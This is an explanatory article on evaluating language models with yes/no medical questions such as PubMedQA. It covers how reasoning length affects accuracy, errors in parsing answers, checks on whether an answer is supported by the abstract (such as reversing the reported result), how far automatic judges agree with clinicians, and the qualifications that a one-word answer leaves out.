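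This makes it hard to say how much reasoning helps. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition maths problems, telling it to reason step by step appeared to add only 2.7 points to its accuracy. But the model had already been reasoning in most of its supposedly direct answers. When they prefilled the reply and cut it off after 16 tokens, the gain was 16.0 points. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, the models were free to reason in the direct condition.

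Yes/no questions about abstracts require less reasoning than competition maths, so models may be less likely to reason without being asked. However, Ariel and colleagues note that users can no longer switch reasoning off in the flagship models of three leading developers, so even a one-word reply from these models may follow hidden reasoning. By contrast, newer "decision models" score a fixed list of options and write no text. They can only choose from that list, so it should include "maybe" or a similar option.

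### Whether reasoning first helps

Early results on PubMedQA favoured direct answers. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, report experiments that began in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The model scored 73.2% when asked for an answer directly. When the researchers first asked it to think step by step, then used a second prompt to ask for the answer that followed, it averaged 59.9% across five versions of the reasoning prompt. On American medical licensing questions, reasoning made almost no difference on average.

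Liévin and colleagues eventually got good results from reasoning with a related model called Codex. They showed it five worked examples, had it answer each question 100 times and took the most common answer. This method scored 78.2%, about the same as PubMedQA's single human annotator.

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) studied the effect of reasoning length in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*. They tested three sizes of Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 and two of MedGemma, which is Gemma 3 with extra medical training. The models have from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model answered 1,000 PubMedQA questions, once with the abstract and once without it.

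They compared several ways of asking. A direct answer took about 20 tokens, and an ordinary step-by-step answer took about 200. For the majority vote, the model produced five step-by-step answers, and the most common one was used. To force longer reasoning, the software sent any reasoning below a minimum length back to the model with an instruction to keep reflecting. In the table, the number before each slash is the accuracy with the abstract and the number after it is the accuracy without, both in per cent.

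| Model | Direct | Step by step | Vote of five | At least 128 tokens | At least 256 | At least 512 | At least 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 74.7 / 43.3 | 77.4 / 35.3 | 75.2 / 42.1 | 76.1 / 42.6 | 74.4 / 43.2 | 73.0 / 45.2 | 70.1 / 50.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0 / 21.2 | 68.4 / 18.1 | 70.1 / 22.3 | 72.1 / 24.2 | 72.2 / 28.1 | 71.1 / 33.2 | 61.3 / 42.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 73.1 / 33.4 | 56.2 / 24.2 | 74.3 / 32.5 | 75.2 / 32.7 | 76.5 / 31.8 | 71.3 / 40.1 | 63.8 / 39.1 |
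| Gemma 3 4B | 60.3 / 24.2 | 64.7 / 20.1 | 70.1 / 23.9 | 76.0 / 25.4 | 74.3 / 27.8 | 66.7 / 32.1 | 65.3 / 40.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 58.5 / 40.2 | 58.6 / 18.0 | 63.1 / 33.7 | 67.3 / 31.1 | 60.7 / 30.5 | 57.6 / 33.2 | 59.0 / 40.1 |

When it answered directly, MedGemma 27B scored 74.7% with the abstract and 43.3% without it. Forcing it to write at least 1,024 tokens raised the score without the abstract to 50.0% and lowered the score with it to 70.1%. With the abstract, the other four models did best when the minimum was 128 or 256 tokens, and scored 8 to 13 points lower when it was 1,024. The scores have a margin of error of about three points either way.

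Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula call this overthinking. They argue that when the answer is in the text, the model needs little reasoning to find it, and further reasoning gives it more chances to switch to a wrong answer. As evidence, they report that 13.2% of MedGemma 4B's initially correct answers became wrong during extended reasoning with the abstract. They compare this with 1.8% for MedGemma 27B on a different set of questions without abstracts, so the model and the questions differ as well as the presence of an abstract.

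When the abstract was included, the effect of reasoning also varied by model and method. Only the two MedGemma models ended up clearly below their direct scores. The three Gemma models gained from short reasoning, then lost most or all of that gain with longer reasoning. On MedGemma 27B, a single ordinary step-by-step pass had roughly the opposite effect to forced reasoning: the model scored slightly higher with the abstract, though within the margin of error, and eight points lower without it.

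One of MedGemma 4B's scores with the abstract looks wrong. The models usually write at least 128 tokens in a single pass of reasoning anyway, so requiring that minimum should score about the same as ordinary step-by-step answering. The two scores were 75.2% and 56.2%. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula think the model's reasoning was erratic, because voting brought the score back to 74.3%. A fault in the prompt or in how answers were read from the replies could also produce such a gap.

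Every score without the abstract is below 55.2%, the score for always answering yes. The models may often have answered "maybe" when they had nothing to read, which would be sensible but correct for only about one question in nine. If so, some of the improvement from forced reasoning would come from the models guessing yes or no more often.

The instruction to keep reflecting may also have contributed to the losses, because it told the model to consider alternative interpretations and check its logic. The same instruction improved scores when the model had no abstract, so it isn't always harmful, but Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula acknowledge that they didn't test other wordings.

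Reasoning also has mixed effects on medical exam questions. In *CLEAR* (2026), it improved most of 17 models across three sets of medical questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning in Qwen models made them slightly more accurate but also slightly less likely to abstain, which is a drawback if the right answer is "maybe". When Sadanandan and Behzadan had MedGemma 4B reason about the MedMCQA questions, it corrected 512 wrong answers but got 750 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

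When the model is given the abstract, short reasoning seems the best starting point, to be compared with answers given without reasoning. The evidence for limiting the length of reasoning comes from small models that aren't built to reason at length, so anyone using a current flagship model should test several reasoning settings on their own questions.

### Errors in reading the reply

If the model writes more than one word, a program called a parser has to find the answer in the text. Most parsers search for fixed patterns, such as "the answer is" followed by a label. They can misread medical prose because it uses the word "no" so often. For example, given the invented reply "There was no sign of harm and complications fell, so the answer is yes," a parser that takes the first "yes" or "no" will record "no". A parser that doesn't check for whole words will also find "no" inside "diagnosis".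 Taking the last match fixes both problems but wrongly records "yes" for "The abstract does not justify answering yes."

Measured accuracy may depend heavily on how answers are extracted, as two studies of the same models on the same 1,000 PubMedQA questions show. With the abstract, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula measured 74.7% accuracy for MedGemma 27B and 73.1% for MedGemma 4B. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured 38.2% and 45.8%, both worse than always answering yes. Sadanandan and Behzadan used pattern matching and counted unreadable replies as wrong. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula also used pattern matching, but had another language model judge the answers, and it agreed with a human on 198 of 200. They failed to extract an answer from only 0.5% to 2% of replies.

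The prompts differed too, so extraction may not explain the whole gap. Sadanandan and Behzadan blame the extraction of answers from generated text, noting that MedGemma 27B scored 64.5% when they read token probabilities instead. But that score is from MedMCQA, so the difference between it and 38.2% doesn't measure how much extraction lowered the score on PubMedQA. A score below what always answering yes would get is a good reason to read some raw replies before drawing conclusions about the model.

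How often pattern matching fails depends heavily on the model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports failure rates for general question sets, including one of school science questions on which the parser failed to read 97.6% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model but almost none from the next size up. Comparing the two models by parsed accuracy would mostly measure differences in how they format their answers. Wang and colleagues found that simple string matching classified 55% of replies to opinion questions correctly, whereas a small model they trained on hand-labelled replies reached 99%.

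Better parsers apply their most reliable rules first. The parser in *SEPAL* (2026) removes the model's reasoning block, looks for an explicit final answer near the end and returns "invalid" if nothing matches. Its developers test it on passages that mention "yes" or "no" without declaring an answer. During development, they still found that their yes/no rule was too narrow for replies such as "A: Yes", and they had to score the affected replies again. They had saved the raw text, so they didn't need to rerun the models.

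Some replies have no answer to extract. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that the parser failed on 1.3% of 500 hand-checked replies to maths problems. Nearly half of these replies contained several contradictory answers. In most of the others, the answer was lost in thousands of tokens or the model kept repeating characters.

Evaluators treat these failures differently. The maths study leaves them out of the accuracy calculation, while *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) counts them as wrong and also reports them separately. Suppose a model answers 390 of 500 questions correctly and the parser can't read 20 of its replies. Its accuracy is 78.0% if those 20 count as wrong and 81.3% if the evaluator drops them. An unreadable reply should never be recorded as a "maybe", because that would make a software fault look like a judgement about the evidence.

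### Closed and open questions

A model may pick the right label but explain it badly, or pick the wrong label but explain it well. Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026), in *AI in respiratory care*, tested six chatbots on the 2025 GOLD report, an international guideline on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. They wrote 30 yes/no, 30 multiple-choice and 30 open questions, and asked each chatbot all 90 every day for a week in December 2025. The chatbots had no text to read and no web access, so the test measured what they had learned in training.

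Al-waqeerah and colleagues combined the yes/no and multiple-choice results into one closed-question score. For open questions, they gave a reply full credit if it followed the guideline completely, 0.7 if it left out secondary details, and 0.3 if it missed or contradicted the main recommendation.

| Chatbot | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Closed questions combined | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
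| Kimi K1.5 | 98.1% | 96.2% | 97.1% | 93.4% |
| Manus | 96.7% | 94.3% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Grok | 97.6% | 91.4% | 94.5% | 96.4% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 95.7% | 92.4% | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.8% | 91.0% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 91.4% | 87.6% | 89.5% | 96.5% |

The models' ranking partly reversed between closed and open questions. Kimi fell from first to fifth, while Gemini rose from last to first. DeepSeek was near the bottom on both. Kimi was also first and Gemini last on the yes/no questions alone, so including multiple-choice questions among the closed ones didn't cause the reversal.

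The differences are less certain than they look. Kimi gave 14 more correct yes/no replies than Gemini over the week, equivalent to Gemini getting two more of the 30 questions wrong each day. The study's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat the daily repeats as separate questions. Even so, the intervals for the two chatbots' scores on open replies overlap. One researcher graded the open replies, though a senior lung specialist checked 90 of them and agreed every time.

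A chatbot's yes/no score poorly predicted how well it answered the open questions. If a system shows users an explanation along with the yes or no, its developers need to test the explanations separately.

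## Checking that the abstract supports the answer

A model can give the right one-word answer without using the abstract. It may reproduce the study's conclusion from its training data, follow a general medical belief (for instance, that statins are good for the heart), or lean towards the more common label, which in PubMedQA is yes. An accuracy score doesn't detect these shortcuts, and all three fail when a new study has a surprising result.

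In this section, a "correct" answer agrees with the best medical evidence, while a "supported" answer only has to follow from the text supplied. If statins make little or no difference to atrial fibrillation after heart surgery, as the better trials suggest, the statin studies provide examples of correct and incorrect answers, both supported and unsupported.

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
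| Correct | "No", given the STICS abstract | "No", given the Hitachi abstract |
| Incorrect | "Yes", given the Hitachi abstract | "Yes", given the STICS abstract |

A model that answers "no" to the question about the Hitachi abstract may be relying on the later trials. Its answer would be correct about statins, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the surgeons in Hitachi found.

Even when the abstract supports an answer, the model may not have used the abstract to reach it. For example, a model could answer "yes" to the question about the Hitachi abstract from memory. An evaluator therefore needs to test both whether the answer follows from the text and whether changing the text changes the answer.

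### An invented trial

The following abstract is invented. Delirium is sudden confusion, which is common in older people after surgery.

> Objective: To test whether earplugs and eye masks worn at night reduce delirium after hip surgery. Methods: We randomly assigned 400 patients aged 65 or over to wear earplugs and an eye mask for three nights after surgery or to receive usual care. Nurses assessed delirium twice a day. Results: Delirium developed in 24 of 200 patients (12%) with earplugs and eye masks and in 44 of 200 (22%) with usual care (p = 0.008). Length of hospital stay did not differ between the groups.

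The question is whether earplugs and eye masks reduce delirium after hip surgery. The table lists seven checks, roughly in order of increasing effort, and the reply a reliable system should give to each.

| Check | What the model or reviewer receives | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original abstract | Yes |
| Remove the abstract | The question alone | Not stated |
| Replace the abstract | An abstract about tick bites | Not stated |
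| Reverse the result | 22% with earplugs and masks, 12% with usual care | No |
| Delete the deciding sentence | Everything except the delirium rates | Not stated |
| Require a quotation | The original, with an instruction to copy the deciding sentence | Yes, with the sentence on delirium rates copied exactly |
| Test the quotation | A second model gets the quotation and the claim that earplugs and masks reduced delirium | Supports |
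| Ask a clinician | The abstract, answer and quotation | Agrees |

The checks need a "not stated" label for results missing from the abstract. PubMedQA's "maybe" can't serve this purpose because its annotators used it for mixed results rather than missing ones. A system that can only answer yes or no will fail three of these checks, no matter how accurately it interprets the abstract.

### Taking the abstract away

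If the model still answers "yes" when given only the question, it has a basis for the answer other than the abstract. It may still use the abstract when given one, but its "yes" to the original abstract is poor evidence that it did. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests models on the critical appraisal of medical articles, found that some questions were about as easy without the article.

It helps to run this check twice. In the first run, the evaluator tells the model to answer only from the supplied text, and the correct reply is "not stated". In the second, the evaluator asks for the model's own best answer. Abstracts that contradict this second answer are the most useful for testing, because answering from memory then gives a different label from answering from the abstract.

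The wording of a question can also give away its answer. Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, trained a model to label claims about COVID-19 as supported, refuted or neither. It was 80.7% accurate when given the evidence and 50.0% when given only the claims. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 40%, so the claims must contain some clues to their labels, though the researchers conclude that there aren't enough for the task.

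Removing the abstract also makes the prompt shorter and more unusual, which may itself make the model more cautious. Substituting an unrelated abstract keeps the format the same and tests whether the model will answer just because it has been given some medical text. An abstract about tick bites is an easy case. A harder one would be a trial of earplugs and eye masks that measured only sleep quality, since a model that relies on matching words might treat it as answering a question about delirium.

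### Reversing the result

The most direct way to test whether the model uses the abstract is to reverse the reported result. In the earplug trial, the evaluator swaps the two delirium rates, and the model's answer should change from yes to no. The evaluator also has to change any wording that reveals the original result, such as "significantly lower". Otherwise the abstract contradicts itself and no answer is clearly right.

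*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) uses pairs of this kind, made from the findings of randomised trials. One claim is that vitamin A significantly increases iron in the blood compared with placebo, and the other is that vitamin A significantly decreases it. The rest of the wording is identical, so a model can't use style to tell which claim is true. The study makes no pairs from trials that found no difference, because these findings have no clear opposite. Similarly, in a yes/no question, swapping 17% and 17.5% would leave the answer at "no" and test nothing, so the evaluator has to write in a clear benefit instead.

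A fair way to score the check is to pass a pair only if the model answers both versions correctly. A model that always answers yes then passes no pairs, and one that answers at random passes about a quarter.

The edited figures should also be believable. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and other facts, each with a document in which the answer had been altered. When GPT-4o's own answer had been right and the document was wrong, it switched to the document's answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. Both models followed the document about 90% of the time when it was right and their own answers had been wrong.

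The further a figure was from the truth, the less likely the models were to use it. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 30 mg when given a document with the correct figure and 45 mg when the figure was changed to 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the figure was changed to 300 mg. An evaluator who changed the delirium rates to 95% and 2% might therefore be testing whether the model rejects implausible figures rather than whether it reads the abstract.

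In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) tested models in a setting closer to one-word answers. They collected 920 pairs of documents that gave opposite answers to health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight, and told models to answer only YES or NO from the document supplied. GPT-4o was 77.5% accurate with no document, 97.5% with a correct one and 64.5% with an incorrect one. GPT-4.1 mini scored 80.2%, 95.5% and 42.3% in the same three conditions.

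Zhang and colleagues treat resistance to incorrect documents as a strength, which it is for a general health adviser but not for a system that reports what a text says. The models were told to answer from the document, yet GPT-4o gave the incorrect document's answer at most 35.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini, though less accurate, followed the instruction better, giving the document's answer up to 57.7% of the time. However, these documents averaged over 2,300 words, and some may not have stated their position clearly. Models would probably follow a short abstract with a plain result more often.

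Language models do seem to follow trial reports. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions from MedEvidence, the test set based on systematic reviews, along with the randomised trials that answer them. They replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unsuitable medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They then gave the 809 altered items to nine models, with the answer options higher, lower, no difference and uncertain.

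The models often chose "uncertain" for the altered treatments when they weren't given the trials, but with the trials they answered much as they had for the real treatments, even if the treatment was a bowling ball or mustard gas. When Mo and colleagues told the models to be sceptical, every model, whatever its size, chose "uncertain" only slightly more often (less than 13 percentage points on average) for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Some models explained the oddity away, with one suggesting that a SIM card might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. Mo and colleagues also tracked how one small model represented the word "toaster" internally. After about six mentions in the altered trials, the model represented a toaster as a medical treatment. This didn't happen when the researchers scattered the word through random trial sentences.

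The ClashEval models resisted absurd doses, but these models accepted absurd treatments, probably because a model has learned a usual dose of olanzapine and can fall back on it, but has learned no result for a toaster as a treatment. If so, learned results are most likely to interfere with answers about well-known treatments, so those are the ones to use for reversed abstracts.

An evaluator can also use the made-up words as a check, by replacing "earplugs and eye masks" with "blirbex" and leaving the results unchanged. The answer should still be yes, but the model can't have any prior beliefs about blirbex to base it on.

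### Deleting the deciding sentence

Without the sentence on delirium rates, the earplug abstract describes a trial of delirium prevention but doesn't give the delirium results, so the correct answer is "not stated". A "yes" must come from memory, belief or guesswork. A "no" suggests that the model used the last sentence, which is about length of stay, as the answer.

This check is harder than the one with an unrelated abstract because everything in the text except the missing result fits the question. Mo and colleagues found that supplying trials reduced the probability one small model gave to "uncertain" almost to zero, measured before the model had written anything. This suggests that the presence of a trial report pushes a model towards a definite answer. Those trials contained results, though, so the study doesn't show what happens when the key result is missing.

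The evaluator should read the remaining text after the deletion, since a conclusion or a second mention of the result may still reveal the answer. If the replies are single labels, software can score them. Longer replies need a judge, and a language model may be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model judges with clinicians on 50 replies to questions that lacked necessary information. All four judges accepted more replies as suitably uncertain than the stricter clinician did.

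### Requiring a quotation

Software can easily check whether a quotation appears in the abstract. It should first standardize spacing, hyphens and special characters, or it will reject accurate quotations. A quotation that still doesn't match is inaccurate or invented.

An exact match between a model's quotation and the abstract shows only that the words are there. A model could answer "yes" and quote an irrelevant sentence, such as the one about length of stay. A fragment can be more misleading because it can read like a finding. The words "earplugs and eye masks worn at night reduce delirium after hip surgery" appear in the abstract, but they come from the objective, where they follow "To test whether". Requiring the model to quote whole sentences prevents this.

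A relevant quotation also doesn't show that the model used it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish a correct citation, where the source supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the source also influenced the answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then find a document to cite. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without it. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were of this kind. Reversing the result in the abstract can detect the problem, because a model that answers from memory will keep its answer and have difficulty finding a sentence to quote in support.

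*MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system can support most of its statements with citations and still get many answers wrong. The system answers medical questions and cites PubMed abstracts. The paper measures citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support a statement at least partly. In one set-up, GPT-4o answered PubMedQA questions from memory, and the system then searched for abstracts to support each statement in its explanation. Citation recall was 75.9% and precision 82.4%, but only 50.6% of the yes, no or maybe answers were right, fewer than if it had always answered yes. When the model could read retrieved abstracts before answering, its accuracy was 75.6%.

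Much of what a model writes around its answer is probably true background, such as "delirium is common after hip surgery". PubMed contains over 20 million abstracts, so the system can usually find one that agrees with that sentence, but the sentence doesn't justify answering yes. For a system that gives one-word answers, the abstract needs to support the answer itself.

### Testing whether the quotation supports the answer

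A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage should also accept the claim. To test this, the evaluator turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "Earplugs and eye masks reduced delirium after hip surgery in this trial", and checks whether the quotation supports it, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to do either.

These labels come from research on checking scientific claims. *Fact or Fiction* (2020) introduced SciFact, a test set that pairs claims with research abstracts. Each "supports" or "refutes" label must be backed by a minimal set of sentences from which an expert could reasonably draw the conclusion. Each label applies only to one claim and one abstract, because deciding whether a claim is true in general would take a systematic review. *SciFact-Open* (2022) uses "not enough info" for abstracts that provide no evidence either way.

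A judge needs clear instructions to distinguish "refutes" from "not enough information". *SciClaims* (2025), a system for checking biomedical claims, uses a prompt which states that evidence doesn't contradict a claim merely by failing to mention it. The prompt also requires the sentences behind each decision, so a person can check them. Trials that found no difference need a separate rule. If delirium rates were 17% and 17.5% in the two groups, a strict judge might say that the trial neither proves nor disproves a benefit. An evaluator who follows PubMedQA's rule should tell the judge to count such a result as refuting the claim.

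Even trained annotators find these boundaries difficult. Sarrouti and colleagues' test set, HealthVer, contains 14,330 pairs of claims and evidence from scientific articles. One claim is that vitamin D lowers the risk of COVID-19. The annotators labelled it as supported by a study in which people who were probably deficient in vitamin D had higher predicted infection rates (21.6% against 12.2%). They labelled it as refuted by a comparison of 51 countries that found no correlation between vitamin D levels and recovery or death. The second study measured recovery and death, not infection, so "not enough information" would arguably be a better label for it.

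HealthVer's rule for claims with several parts is also too lenient for this purpose. The annotators chose "supports" if the evidence backed one part and was neutral on the rest. By that rule, the earplug trial would support the claim that earplugs and eye masks reduce delirium and improve memory. A developer who uses a checker trained on HealthVer should first split each answer into single claims.

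Language models judge answers better when they are given the abstract. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write plausible wrong answers to 10,000 PubMedQA questions, then asked other models to tell them from the right ones. GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.737 without the abstract and 0.877 with it. For the hardest wrong answers, it rose from 0.625 to 0.811. Those answers had fooled all three models used for filtering, so a judge's score on everyday mistakes could well be higher. Warner and colleagues include the test in their 2026 collection.

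Incomplete answers were the hardest to detect. A small Qwen model caught 54% of them, compared with 77% of answers that invented methods or figures, though there were only about 50 of the latter. Pandit and colleagues give the example of an incomplete answer saying that penicillin treats strep throat because it "kills bacteria". This is true, and an abstract could easily support it, so the answer would pass an entailment check.

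### How far automatic judges agree with experts

Researchers usually report agreement between a judge and an expert as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters here because most answers about abstracts are supported. Suppose a clinician and a judge each call 90% of answers supported. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. A judge with 90% agreement may therefore be mediocre at finding the unsupported answers.

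Wang and colleagues compared several citation judges with medical doctors. The table shows agreement (kappa) on whether a statement was fully supported and whether an individual citation supported it at least partly.

| Who is compared with the doctors | Full support for the statement | Some support from the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Another doctor | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.54 |
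| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| SciFive-MedNLI, a medical entailment model | 0.26 | 0.19 |

None of the judges matched a second doctor, and the specialised medical model did worst of the four. Oddly, two small general models beat GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that the small models may have been trained on more medical literature, but they can't check this. Choosing a judge by its size or reputation would be unwise.

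Other studies report better agreement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared kappas from ten of them. The kappas ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78, but many of the tasks, such as rating the quality of medical images, had little to do with checking support. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered them, so a model may also be unreliable at marking replies to reversed abstracts. Li, Li and colleagues also note that a judge from the same family as the model it marks may miss the same errors, so the two should come from different developers.

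Using several models as judges can help. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models decided whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. Its kappa with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the jury was probably about as good as one physician. Finding a fact in a summary is also easier than deciding whether a result answers a question.

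*AI Consilium* (2026), a test of medical second opinions, recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. For abstracts, this means measuring separately how well the judge recognises "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information", since it could be good at one and poor at another.

A clinician should therefore review a sample of answers without knowing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include some answers that passed every automatic check, because those are the ones users will see. The doctors' agreement with each other on citations (a kappa of 0.66) suggests that two reviewers are better than one. If the reviewers find no unsupported answers among n, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Finding none in 60 answers is compatible with a rate of 5%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 answers.

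### When the abstract is wrong

One objection is that a model should sometimes overrule the abstract, such as when a misprint has swapped the two groups or the journal has retracted the study. Mo and colleagues give the example of a fabricated trial reporting that heroin improves health, which few people would want a medical system to accept as grounds for answering "yes". They don't propose a general rule for when a model should stop following the text, but they argue that current models follow it too readily.

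The objection is a good one, but when a model overrides an abstract, its reply should make that clear. If a system answers "no" when given the original earplug abstract, the user will assume that the trial found no benefit. They can't tell that the model overrode the trial's result, and they have no chance to notice if what it learned in training is out of date. For the Hitachi abstract, a reply could be "Yes in this study, but later trials found little or no difference". *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026), which proposes a more transparent way to handle such conflicts, observes that existing methods tend to favour either the text or the model's memory.

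A one-word answer cannot express doubt about the evidence, so the system needs a separate warning. Asking the model for one may not be enough. Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. The first was to have another model flag implausible evidence beforehand. The second was to have the model answer from memory, then show it that answer alongside the trials. Both remedies made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept the evidence.

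It is probably safer to get the model's answer from the abstract separately from its answer from general knowledge. The system can ask the question in two separate requests, one with the abstract and one without, and use ordinary software to compare the replies. If they differ, the user sees the answer from the abstract, with a note that the model answered differently from general knowledge. The user can't tell from the note which answer is right, and sometimes the two will differ because a good new study has overturned an old belief. For a dangerous treatment such as heroin, the developer can have the system withhold a yes and send the abstract to a person instead.

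## Finding the qualifications that one word leaves out

A yes can follow from the abstract and still mislead, because it leaves out the conditions attached to the result. Models can already tell positive trials from negative ones with little trouble. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, which tested OpenAI models on 250 cancer abstracts, the 2024 model o1 had an F1 score of 0.98 when given the methods, results and conclusions. But a trial may be labelled positive whether it extended patients' lives by a year or by two weeks.

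### A checklist

A qualification is any condition, limit or doubt in the source that restricts what a yes or no means. The table lists ten kinds to look for, each with an invented example. The outcome example uses a surrogate outcome, which is a measurement (such as bone density) that stands in for something patients notice (such as fractures).

| What to check | Question and answer | What the answer hides |
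|---|---|---|
| Who was studied | Does the vaccine prevent shingles? Yes | Everyone in the trial was under 70, and the person asking is 85 |
| Comparator | Does the new painkiller work? No | It did no better than ibuprofen, which works well |
| Dose and duration | Does the drug help people sleep? Yes | The trial lasted two weeks, and the patient wants it for years |
| Outcome | Does the drug help people with osteoporosis? Yes | Bone density rose, but patients had just as many fractures |
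| Size of effect | Does the gel relieve knee pain? Yes | Pain fell by 3 points on a 100-point scale |
| Confidence interval | Does the drug reduce deaths? No | The interval runs from 60% fewer deaths to 50% more |
| Subgroups | Does surgery relieve back pain? No | Patients with a trapped nerve improved |
| Harms | Does the drug prevent strokes? Yes | Serious bleeding doubled |
| Study design | Does coffee protect the liver? Yes | Researchers only observed people who already drank it |
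| Authors' hedges | Does the diet prevent migraine? Yes | The authors wrote "may" and asked for a larger trial |

Researchers who compare enough subgroups or measure enough outcomes will usually find an apparent benefit by chance. The trapped-nerve result is worth mentioning if the researchers planned that comparison in advance, but otherwise it's mostly a reason to run another trial.

### Two trials that both earn a yes

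Suppose two trials each compare a drug with a placebo for preventing a complication of surgery. The first has 100 patients in each group and the second has 10,000. The difference between drug and placebo is statistically significant in both trials (p is about 0.005 in the first and 0.03 in the second), so PubMedQA's rule gives "yes" for both.

The number needed to treat is how many patients must take the drug for one of them to avoid the complication:

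Number needed to treat = 1 ÷ (rate without the drug − rate with the drug)

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with placebo | 33% | 2.0% |
| Rate with the drug | 16% | 1.6% |
| Risk ratio | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Number needed to treat | about 6 | 250 |
| 95% confidence interval for that number | 3.5 to 19 | 130 to about 3,200 |

Suppose both drugs cause serious bleeding in one patient in 100. Among 1,000 patients, the first drug prevents 170 complications and causes 10 bleeds, while the second prevents 4 complications and also causes 10 bleeds. Some patients would still accept the second drug if the complication were death, but hardly anyone would if it were a day of nausea.

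The number needed to treat also depends on the patients' starting risk. If the second drug still lowered risk by a fifth in patients with a 20% chance of the complication, doctors would need to treat only 25 of them to prevent one case. The number applies only to the period the trial covered, so a system that shows it should also give the starting risk and the period.

### When "no" means that nobody knows

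In another invented trial, 50 patients get a drug and 50 get a placebo. Five patients in the drug group (10%) and ten in the placebo group (20%) develop the complication. The p-value is about 0.16, so the reference answer under PubMedQA's rule is "no".

The complication rate was half as high with the drug, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 24 fewer complications per 100 patients to 4 more. The trial provides little evidence of an effect, but it doesn't provide evidence that there is no effect.

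A trial this small was unlikely to settle the question. Even if the drug truly cut the risk from 20% to 10%, a trial with 50 patients per group would reach statistical significance only about 29% of the time, so about seven in ten such trials would produce a "no" for a useful drug. An 80% chance of detecting the benefit would require roughly 200 patients per group.

A trial with 5,000 patients per group and a 10% complication rate in both would provide evidence that the treatment has no large benefit, because the confidence interval for the difference extends only about 1.2 percentage points either side of zero.

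If a clinician sets the smallest worthwhile benefit at 5 fewer complications per 100 patients, the large trial supports "no" and the small one is inconclusive. The same check applies to a "yes". In the trial with rates of 33% and 16%, the least favourable end of the interval is about 5 fewer complications per 100, so the drug just meets that threshold. In the trial with rates of 2.0% and 1.6%, the least favourable end is 0.03 fewer per 100, which falls well short of it.

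### Writing out what the answer implies

An evaluator can find the missing qualifications in four steps:

1. Write out everything a reasonable reader would take the yes or no to mean.
2. Split that claim into parts.
3. Mark each part as stated, contradicted or absent in the abstract.
4. Count the parts that are contradicted or absent. These are the qualifications lost.

Take the invented trial of earplugs and eye masks after hip surgery. A reader who sees only "yes" may believe all of the following.

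| Part of the implied claim | What the abstract contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer patients developed delirium than with usual care | 12% against 22% | Stated |
| The earplugs and masks caused the difference | Random assignment | Stated |
| The benefit is large enough to matter | 10 fewer cases per 100, or one for every 10 patients treated | Stated |
| Adults of any age benefit | Only patients aged 65 or over | Absent |
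| Earplugs work without a mask | Patients wore both | Absent |
| One night is enough | Patients wore them for three nights | Absent |
| The nurses' expectations didn't affect their assessments | Nothing on whether they knew who wore what | Absent |
| Nobody came to harm | Nothing on harms | Absent |
| Patients went home sooner | Length of stay did not differ | Contradicted |

The answer "yes" is supported, but it leaves out six qualifications. Four of them can be added from the abstract, as in "yes, in patients aged 65 or over who wore both for three nights, though they didn't go home sooner". Readers have to check the full paper for the other two, which are harms and the nurses' assessments.

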